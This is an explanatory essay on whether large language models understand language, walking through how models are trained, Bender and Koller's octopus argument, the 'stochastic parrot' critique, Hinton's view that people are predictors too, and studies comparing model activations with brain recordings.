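# Whether large language models understand language and the world

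## What the question asks and how a language model works

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They hold conversations, explain things, write working programs and prove theorems. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether the models understand anything or only imitate people who do.

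Descartes granted that someone might build a machine that utters words, but he thought it inconceivable that one could sensibly answer whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with that passage because language models now appear to do what Descartes ruled out.

### What there is to understand

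The verb "understand" takes at least three kinds of object, and people in this debate often switch between them without saying so. A person can understand an utterance, which means grasping what the speaker said and what she was trying to achieve by saying it. A person can also understand a subject, such as cookery or contract law, or understand why something is so.

Suppose an Italian cook in an Alpine hut at 3,000 metres tells a visitor to leave the pasta in for a few more minutes. The visitor speaks Italian, so he understands her and does it, though he knows nothing about cooking at altitude. The cook knows which dishes take longer, by how much, and when to use a pressure cooker, but she may not know why. A physicist at the next table could explain that air pressure is lower at that height, so water boils at about 90°C and the pasta cooks more slowly, but the physicist speaks no Italian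 and didn't understand the exchange.

Software can also handle language without handling the physical world, or the reverse, whether or not either ability counts as understanding. A simulation of boiling liquids can get every temperature right without processing any language, and a voice assistant can add three minutes to a timer on request without using any physics. The question "Does it understand?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies what is to be understood. An argument that models cannot grasp what speakers intend, for instance, does not settle whether they understand organic chemistry.

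### From text to probabilities

A language model operates on tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words that need not mean anything. A separate program, called a tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

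The first and longest-established stage of training is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The notation is P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it. The training program then looks up which token actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model produces these (invented) figures:

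| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability P | Loss, −ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The keys | to | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The keys to | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The keys to the | cabinet | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The keys to the cabinet are | missing | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The losses add up to about 18, or 3.0 per token. This is the average loss from guessing among roughly 20 (e³) equally likely tokens each time. An optimization algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers on the network's connections, to reduce the loss on this text. It then moves on to more text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that the largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, had 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens.

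Nobody could reliably predict "keys" after "The", so the loss never falls to zero. The word "are" is more predictable, and a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6 cuts the loss at that point from 0.51 to 0.11. To do so consistently across many such sentences, the model has to base its prediction on the plural "keys" and not on the singular "cabinet" just before the verb. Training might produce something like the grammatical rule or a shortcut that works on most sentences, and the two could have nearly the same loss on ordinary text. A good part of the dispute about understanding is about which of these training produces, in grammar and elsewhere.

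The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which revises them. These numbers are the model's internal activity ("activations", in the technical literature). They differ with every text, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

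Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, whose central mechanism is attention. At every layer, and for every token, attention computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in proportion to their relevance. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" to "class". Each layer has several attention "heads" that work in parallel and can specialize in different relations, such as the one between a subject and its verb. Older recurrent networks compressed all the preceding text into one fixed-size summary and lost early details, whereas a transformer can use any earlier token that fits into its input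 window.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training a model to predict the next token produces a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and it may well continue a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues, then collect human ratings of its outputs and train it to produce more of what the raters prefer.

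A program can check some answers without a human rater. Developers can reward a model when its code passes the tests, when its sum is correct or when a proof checker accepts its proof. Such rewards suit what the industry calls reasoning models, which produce working before the answer. The working consists of tokens like any other text, but the reward depends on the answer it leads to, and the working need not resemble anything a person wrote. Many systems also use tools. The model outputs a search query or code, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text on which the model bases its next tokens. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models also process images and audio as tokens.

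"Trained only on string prediction" is therefore a fair description of a text-only base model but a poor one of an assistant in 2026. The assistant has also been trained using human judgements, checks that pass or fail depending on how a program runs, and often pictures. This matters because the best-known argument against understanding concerns systems that learn only from form, which is the observable marks, sounds or bytes of language, as opposed to their meaning. But a critic can answer that a rating or a passed test is one more signal about which strings to produce, and that nothing in it connects the word "cabinet" to cabinets.

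In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe a popular argument that they call the redescription fallacy. It holds that because pretraining minimizes next-token error, a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. This ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. They are right that the argument fails, but its failure does not show that any model reasons or understands. To show that, they say, researchers often have to study the trained models themselves.

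### What counts as evidence

One of the two standard ways to look inside a language model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given feature from the model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information, but the model may not use it.

An intervention is a deliberate change that researchers make to a model's activity to test whether its behaviour changes as they predict. Millière and Buckner cite 2022 experiments by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity and found that it then did worse at matching verbs to subjects. This result is much better evidence that the model had relied on the information.

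Test scores also need careful interpretation. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity the test is supposed to reveal. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a good reply for every possible conversation and looked up its answers. It would perform flawlessly, but most philosophers would deny it any intelligence, as Millière and Buckner wrote in 2024. Language models are not lookup tables like this, since they produce text that their training data does not contain. But a milder version of the problem is common, in which test questions appear in the training data or a superficial cue goes with the right answer. A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested.

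People disagree about how far to push this suspicion. The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) is a test in which a system must say what a pronoun refers to, in sentences that its designers expected to require common sense. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay from 2020, describes a 2015 panel at which someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she replied. Systems later scored above 90%, and researchers found flaws that made the test easier than its designers had hoped. But the essay also points out that no evidence could persuade a sceptic who gives Morgenstern's answer every time a system passes a test.

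### The dispute since 2018

The current debate took shape in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds language software. In July 2018 the linguist Emily Bender taught a tutorial on meaning for the field's engineers. Its premise, according to the programme, ACL 2018's *Tutorials* (2018), was that NLP has to draw on what is known about how people express and understand communicative intents, the effects a speaker means to have on a hearer. The same year, people argued at length on Twitter about whether a model that learns from raw text alone could learn what sentences mean. *Learning Meaning in NLP*, a newsletter item written the week after that argument, took the middle position that predicting text gives some signal about meaning, but a fuller notion of meaning needs more explicit assumptions built into the model.

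In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller formalized the negative answer with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a cable. They claimed that if a system learns from nothing but form, it has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In 2021 Bender and other colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by their statistics without reference to meaning. The phrase is still in use, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a choice between models that understand and models that are stochastic parrots.

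In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, 51% of those who took a side agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other sensory data. The statement concerns what some model could do in principle, so the result doesn't measure whether respondents thought the models of 2022 understood language. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and respondents were to use the definition they thought the community should use.

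The 327 respondents were active NLP researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Since 61% of the American respondents agreed that a model could learn to understand language from text, but only 31% of the Europeans did, agreement in a more representative sample might well have been below half. Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some apparently believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-only test could establish that it had.

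A later survey looks more favourable to the models. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change since 2022, but that interpretation is shaky because the question was different, the sample was broader, and leaving a box empty is not the same as saying that models understand. Only 53% ticked embodiment, for example, which a chatbot plainly lacks. Around 71% of respondents denied that current systems are intelligent.

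### What the rival views take understanding to be

Some recent work gives a qualified answer rather than a yes or no. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on the criteria. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything", and credits models with functional understanding in bounded domains but not with the human, experiential kind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a series of tiers of understanding and use findings about models' internal workings to fill them in. Even a graded answer needs an account of what the grades measure. Six such accounts are in use, which overlap in places and are not all about the same thing.

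- On the imitation view, to understand an utterance is to connect its form to something outside language, above all to what the speaker intends. A system that has learned from form alone can only imitate speakers who make that connection.
- Defenders of parity reply that people are predictors too. If human understanding is itself a sophisticated kind of prediction, the fact that a model predicts is no reason to deny that it understands.
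- For inferentialists, understanding a concept is a matter of grasping how it connects with others: what entitles one to apply it, what follows from it and what it excludes. Someone who calls a thing a cabinet should be ready to infer that it can hold other things.
- Others look for a world model, an internal representation whose structure mirrors that of a domain and on which the system's success depends. This is a view about subject matters, and probes and interventions bear on it most directly.
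- The explanatory view is about understanding why. The test is whether a system can explain something and reason about new cases: would the pasta in the Alpine hut still need the extra minutes in a pressure cooker?
- According to the last view, understanding is a conscious grasp, so that there has to be something it is like for the system to understand. A system without experience would then understand nothing, however well it explained the pasta.

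## The view that language models only imitate text

People who hold the imitation view agree that language models write fluent and often useful text, but deny that the models connect any of it with what speakers mean. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) states this view most carefully ("NLU" is natural language understanding). The paper won a prize at the field's main conference that year, and *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts the arguments the paper set off there and on Twitter.

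### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the observable form of language and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. On this account, understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

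A listener works out what a speaker intends by starting from conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context. If a photographer asks a model to "do a Napoleon", the model has to infer from the name, and from what photographers usually want, that she should put a hand inside her coat. Intents can also be about things that aren't physical, such as a bank account or a world the speaker has imagined.

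With these definitions the argument runs as follows:

1. To understand language is to grasp how expressions relate to communicative intents.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
3. The data from which a language model learns contain only form.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out how it relates to anything outside language.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, and does not understand language.

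Bender and Koller argue that neither more data nor a better network would help, but they use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. They exempt systems that also learn from pictures, or from texts that people have labelled with semantic relations (such as one sentence following from another), because such data contain more than form. Most current assistants therefore fall outside the argument as they stated it.

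The fourth premise goes back to 1990, when Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who speaks no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because it defines every word using only other Chinese words. Millière and Buckner observe that a model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which without learning what any of them refer to.

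Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it. English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a person speaking Mandarin, but not from Mandarin television. These findings count against the claim that children learn a language just by hearing it. They are weaker evidence about machines, since a way of learning that fails for an infant watching television might work for a system trained on trillions of words.

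### The octopus, the Java code and the photographs

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

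At first A only wants to chat about her day, and O may well fool her. Small talk is mainly social, so a reply only has to fit the conversation. Bender and Koller thus concede that a system could hold some conversations without having learned any meaning.

Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult. But he has noticed that B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. If A is pleased, it is because she has read a meaning into the reply, and people credit such a system with understanding for the same reason.

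Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs B for a way to make a weapon. A stock reply would not help, so O would have to connect the words to sticks and bears and devise something that works. Bender and Koller claim that he fails. Their argument that O lacks understanding therefore also predicts a task he will be unable to do.

The bear question also calls for reasoning and inventiveness, so O might fail it for reasons that have little to do with meaning. The Java case avoids this problem. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program and report the result. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and patently unfair. They take the unfairness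 as evidence that the model hasn't learned what Java means, because a system that had could pass the test. The case involves no speaker's mind or physical object, so the argument can't be dismissed as a demand for human intentions or a body.

In a related case, a model learns from English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing linking the two. The test is to say how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. The model has learned from both words and images but still lacks the connection between them.

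### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which was mostly about harm. The paper warned about the cost of ever larger models, the prejudices in their training data and the damage that fluent text can do. In one of its cases, translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police took the translation for what he had meant and arrested him.

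Their explanation of this mistake extends the catapult story. Readers automatically build a partial picture of whoever produced a text, including what that person believes and wants, even when nobody is there. A language model, however, works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, according to how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

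Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that a language model's text is based on communicative intent, a model of the reader's state of mind, or a model of the world. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This gives some support to the first two denials but none to the third, because a system might learn a model of the world from the content of the text even if no listener was ever involved. Settling whether it has one requires evidence about the internal workings of trained models.

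"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on comprehension tests, and cites evidence that scores collapsed when researchers removed superficial cues from the test items. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well at identifying the assumption behind an argument. It fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the items, so that words such as "not" no longer gave the answer away. On another test, of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored well below chance on items where relying on shared words led to the wrong answer. These results show that BERT had not learned what the tests were meant to measure, but results from one early model can't show that every later model does well for the same reason.

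Slides on Bender and Koller from one of Bender's courses show that she was still teaching their 2020 argument when her students were asking about ChatGPT. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Titus (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that a model's behaviour is best explained by its sensitivity to statistical properties of text and not to what the text means. A better explanation of that behaviour could overturn this argument, whereas Bender and Koller's is meant to hold however models behave.

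### Models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, and several co-authors think language models should be compared with writing, print, libraries and internet search rather than with minds. Like them, a language model is a technology people use to pass on what other people have found out. On this view, the question of whether a model understands does not apply, just as it does not apply to a library.

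Henry Farrell, one of those co-authors, explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* A child has to solve an "inverse problem", working out the structure of a changing world from the data that reach her senses, partly by trying things. A model works on the text people wrote after they had solved this problem. It can summarize, reorganize and combine what they found, but it has no direct way to test a guess against physical reality and correct itself. Farrell also compares models to markets and bureaucracies, which make a complicated society manageable by simplifying it, and lose information in the process.

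This view doesn't depend on a definition of meaning, and it is consistent with models being very useful. It implies that models should be good at transmitting knowledge and bad at discovering new causal relationships, and Farrell reports that children do better than models at discovering them. The argument is weaker for a model that was rewarded in training for writing code that passed tests, because such a model gets feedback on the results of what it tries, though only inside a computer. Being a cultural technology also doesn't rule out understanding, since a human teacher who passes on what others discovered may or may not understand it.

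### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

The conclusion that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone can seem to follow from the definitions, if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language and the training data are assumed to contain only language. Defenders of meaning as conceptual role reject that definition. Bender and Koller answer that any account without the link ignores the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. That answer is reasonable for instructions and warnings. Someone who could restate "leave the pasta in" in twenty ways, but had no idea that it was about pasta, would be missing something.

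But the definition supports less of the argument than it seems to. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) point out that Bender and Koller make two claims. The first is that a system without access to the world can't identify what words refer to. This follows fairly directly if meaning is identifying things in the world. The second is that such a system can't even emulate someone who understands. No definition of "meaning" could establish that, because it is a claim about what the system will be able to do.

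Even the claim about identifying things assumes that a learner cannot infer the link from form. People often infer what they have never observed. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to early astronomers, who saw only lights moving across the sky and for a long time explained them with wrong theories. A preference for simple theories helped them find better ones, and O could likewise look for the simplest account of the islands that explains the messages. He might also notice that the messages change with the tides, which he can feel.

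The analogy has a gap, however. O might get every relation right and still not know which things are related, because quite different things related in the same way would fit the messages equally well. The tides would help him identify the things, but they are a point of contact with the world, and the argument is that he needs such contact.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, think that the demand for direct contact is too strict even for people. People learn most of what they know from others rather than from direct contact, and the texts from which models learn reflect centuries of observation. Harnad's dictionary example suggests a reply, which is that readers can learn about Antarctica from books because they already know what cold is. Some contact with the world is therefore necessary, and the dispute is over whether the writers' contact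 is enough for a system that learns from their writing. Later philosophers have argued that reference, at least, can be inherited in this way from a community of speakers.

### Text that contains more than bare form

Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. One might contain the lines `x = 3; y = x + 2; assert y == 5`. Since programmers mostly assert things that are true, such lines show what the code does. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but argue that its developer would first have to equip it to recognize and interpret the tests, which would amount to partial grounding.

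This reply fails for a next-token predictor. When the text breaks off after `assert y ==`, giving a high probability to 5 lowers the model's loss, whether or not the model has been told what an assertion is. Real training data contain a lot of such code, along with comments and printed outputs. If these count as form, then form carries information about what programs do. If they count as grounding, then the models in use did not learn from form alone. Either way, the argument no longer applies to Java as it occurs on GitHub. It may still apply to coconuts, which, unlike a program's output, cannot appear in a text.

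Merrill and colleagues studied how much an ideal learner could get from such information. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, which gives it far more information than any collection of text does. It succeeds if, after finitely many questions about each expression, it can store enough to tell, for every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

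The answer depends on whether an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, "2+6" is always worth 8. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent, and they prove that the learner always succeeds with one. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first that has the same value as the expression, and stores that string's position in the order. It therefore stores the position of "8" for both "2+6" and "5+3".

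This method fails when programs contain variables, because `x` can be 3 in one program and 40 in another. To prove the negative result, Merrill and colleagues construct programs with a hidden constant M, which may be infinite. Each program contains some number n and a function, `leq()`, that returns True if n is smaller than M. The learner has to find out when `leq()` and `True` have the same value. Suppose it checks n = 3, n = 50 and n = 1,000, finds that the values match each time, and stops. M might be infinite, in which case the values always match, or it might be 1,001, in which case they differ from n = 1,001 onwards. However many values of n the learner checks, some finite M will fit all the results.

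The proof is sound, but it shows less than the abstract implies when it mentions fundamental limits. A human programmer who had to discover M by the same questions would also fail, so the proof doesn't identify a weakness specific to language models. It also requires the learner to be right for every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker.

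*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the distinction on real networks. It trained models of the same types as GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language. The models learned to compare and evaluate the expressions, but performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed only the transparency. If the value of a logical expression counts as its meaning, as it does on the Java account, then the models learned meaning from form alone in this small language, and the claim that there is "a priori no way" to do so is too strong. The drop still gives the sceptic some support, because ordinary language is full of expressions such as "she" and "here" whose reference changes with the context.

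### The bear and the sum

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the bear question. One answer began, "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." Another answer was to hug the bear and die. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but did not know what any of the words meant.

Later models answer the question sensibly, but this is poor evidence that they understand it. The paper and years of discussion about it are now on the web, along with a great deal of advice about bears, and are very probably in the training data. O had only two people's messages to learn from. Current assistants have also had the further training that Bender and Koller exempted from their argument. The later models' success does show that GPT-2's failure was a poor guide to how later systems would perform. A better test of understanding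 would use an invented emergency that nobody has written about.

Arithmetic is a better test, since new sums are easy to make up. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". Guerzhoy points out that small transformers have since learned to add whole numbers, so this prediction was wrong. The theory of Merrill and colleagues gives reason to expect that success, because a sum has the same value in every context and texts contain many examples with the right answer. Learning to add from text therefore does not prove that a model could learn from text what a coconut is.

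Bender and Koller also wrote that accurate translation by a system trained on unpaired texts in two languages would seem to contradict them. But they added that such a result might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Morgenstern gave the same answer about the Winograd test, and it has the same drawback here.

### Prediction, memory and new text

In popular use, "stochastic parrot" often comes with the remark that a model only predicts the next token, which is the redescription fallacy again. Gomes and Shyam object to the remark on similar grounds. They say that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring language, and that this implies nothing about how the system then uses it. Bender and Koller do not commit the fallacy, because they argue from what is missing from the training data. Millière and Buckner accept that training data plausibly limit what a model can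 learn.

"Parrot" also suggests repetition. The extreme case is Ned Block's machine, now usually called Blockhead, which answers from stored replies. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus without meaning would need something similar, and would have to memorize infinitely many replies because people keep having new things to say. If memorizing replies were the only way to succeed without meaning, a model that coped with new situations would have to have learned some meaning.

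Language models memorize only part of their training text. The studies that Millière and Buckner cite found that models reproduce some passages word for word but can store only a limited amount. A rough calculation makes this limit plausible. The largest Llama 2 model was trained on about 29 tokens per weight. A weight typically takes up two bytes, and 29 tokens of English come to more than a hundred characters. Even with very good compression, the model could not have stored most of the text word for word.

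Models also produce new text, but that is not enough to refute the 2021 claim. A system that stitches together pieces of old text will routinely produce new sentences. Counting them does not show how the system chooses the pieces, which is what matters.

Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who says that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases close enough to their training examples but become unreliable on cases far from them. The evidence is that small changes in the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse. But "close enough" needs a measure fixed before the test. Otherwise the sceptic can say that any case the model gets right was close to the training data and any case it gets wrong was far from it, and no result could count against the view.

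## The reply that people are predictors too

Critics often argue that because language models learn by predicting text, they don't understand it. Opponents of this argument reply that brains may also work by prediction. The weak form of this reply is much easier to defend than the strong form.

### What each form needs

The weak form says that "it only predicts" cannot by itself rule out understanding. If neuroscientists established that everything a brain does comes down to predicting its next input, almost everyone would conclude that a predictor can understand, rather than that people had never understood a sentence. The weak form needs only this possibility, so it would hold even if brains turned out to work differently. But it doesn't show that any language model understands anything.

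The strong form says that models understand language as people do, because both predict. It needs two premises:

1. Human understanding of language consists in a certain kind of prediction.
2. Language models do the same kind of prediction.

A phone keyboard also predicts the next word, and nobody thinks it understands the message. Someone who holds the strong form therefore has to say which kind of prediction amounts to understanding, and then show that both brains and models do it. Showing that brains predict isn't enough, because comprehension might use prediction without consisting of it, much as reading uses the eyes.

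Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander, argues for the weak form by separating what shaped a system from how the system works. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproducing. Within a lifetime, on Alexander's account, the brain learns by predicting what its senses will deliver next. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet adding doesn't feel like predicting anything. Next-token training also leaves open how a trained model gets its answers, which is why the redescription fallacy is a mistake. But Alexander also writes that the structures inside both people and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", and the analogy can't establish that, because the training goal doesn't show what kind of process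 training produced.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds the strong form of this view. "We understand language in much the same way as these large language models," he said in a 2024 talk (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). In 1985 Hinton built a network with about 1,000 weights that learned from 100 examples to predict the next word in three-word strings. He meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. The network learned a set of features for each word ("lion" and "tiger", for example, might share the features "large" and "feline") and used the features of the words so far to predict those of the next word. Large models do this on a vast scale, and Hinton says "that is understanding". He thinks people do it too because rival theories, which hold that the mind applies symbolic rules, never produced a working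 system. That counts against those theories, but a brain without symbolic rules could still work quite differently from a transformer.

Hinton also makes an argument that doesn't depend on brains. He says that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", so training for good prediction forces a model to understand. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), objects that he spends a lot of time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete himself. If an expert can come up with suitable replies partly on autopilot, such replies are weaker evidence of understanding in anyone, so the comparison with people also weakens the case that models understand.

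### The predictive brain

Predictive-processing theories, whose best-known advocates include the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, hold that the brain constantly predicts its own input. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes how this would work for language, in a hierarchy that runs from sounds up through syllables, words and phrases to meaning. At each level, the brain compares a prediction from above with the signal from below, and the difference, called the prediction error, travels both up and down the hierarchy.

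Antonello and Huth (2024) note in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that neuroscientists originally proposed predictive coding for vision. This is a problem for the strong form, because if the brain also uses prediction to process edges and patches of light, then it does a lot of predicting that nobody would call understanding.

There is good evidence that predictability affects comprehension. People read unexpected words more slowly, and these words produce a larger electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after they appear. But because these effects come after the word, they might only mean that an unexpected word is harder to fit into the sentence. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* (2019) endorses the view that comprehension probably combines prediction with integrating each word after it appears.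 If that view is right, prediction is only part of human comprehension, and the first premise of the strong form is false.

### Language models and brain recordings

Researchers have tried to test the similarity directly. They give a person and a model the same text, then fit a regression that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal activity. The "brain score" is how well the regression predicts recordings that were not used to fit it.

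Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, did this with 43 models and three sets of recordings. In one set, the best model, GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2), accounted for all the variation that remained after allowing for noise. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing fundamentally shapes human comprehension. Even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, predicted brain activity fairly well. The researchers took this to mean that the architecture itself contributes to the fit.

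Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs that people predict a word before they hear it. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. The guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to give higher probabilities to the words that people found easier to guess (r = 0.79).

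Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast, without being told to predict anything. A regression could use the vector for a word to predict some of their brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say that word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the activity beforehand fitted GPT-2's prediction, and the activity afterwards fitted the word the patients heard. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share the principle of next-word prediction, though they add that the two process words through different mechanisms.

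Their figures also pose a problem for Hinton. The most common human guess was right for about 37% of the words and GPT-2's for about 36%, so on this podcast GPT-2 predicted about as well as people did. Yet GPT-2 also advised punching the bear and couldn't reliably add three and five. Evidently a model can predict ordinary text about as well as people do without understanding as much as they do. Hinton could reply that "really good" prediction means something far better than GPT-2's, but then he would need to say how good prediction must be before it requires understanding.

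### What explains the fit?

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They concentrated on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences and a scanner recorded a brain image after each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both the training and the test data. Brain images taken close together in time tend to be alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage, and none about language. It predicted the brain images better than GPT2-XL did, and in the dataset's two experiments it accounted for 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained.

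They then kept each passage wholly in the training data or wholly in the test data. The untrained GPT2-XL now added nothing to two simple facts about a sentence, its length and its position in the passage. The trained model did better, but most of its success was also easy to explain:

| Features | Share of what trained GPT2-XL explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
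| The same, plus word vectors that ignore context | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the raw variation in this test. In the dataset recorded with electrodes, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the model's success, and in the third dataset the model did no better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues caution that the model's advantage might be larger in datasets with much more recording from each person.

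Antonello and Huth raise an objection that would apply even if a model fit the brain well. A model trained on prediction may learn features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may represent the same features for other reasons. A translator and a proofreader, for example, both need to know which noun is the subject of a verb, but they do different jobs. A match between a model and a brain is therefore poor evidence that both have prediction as their goal.

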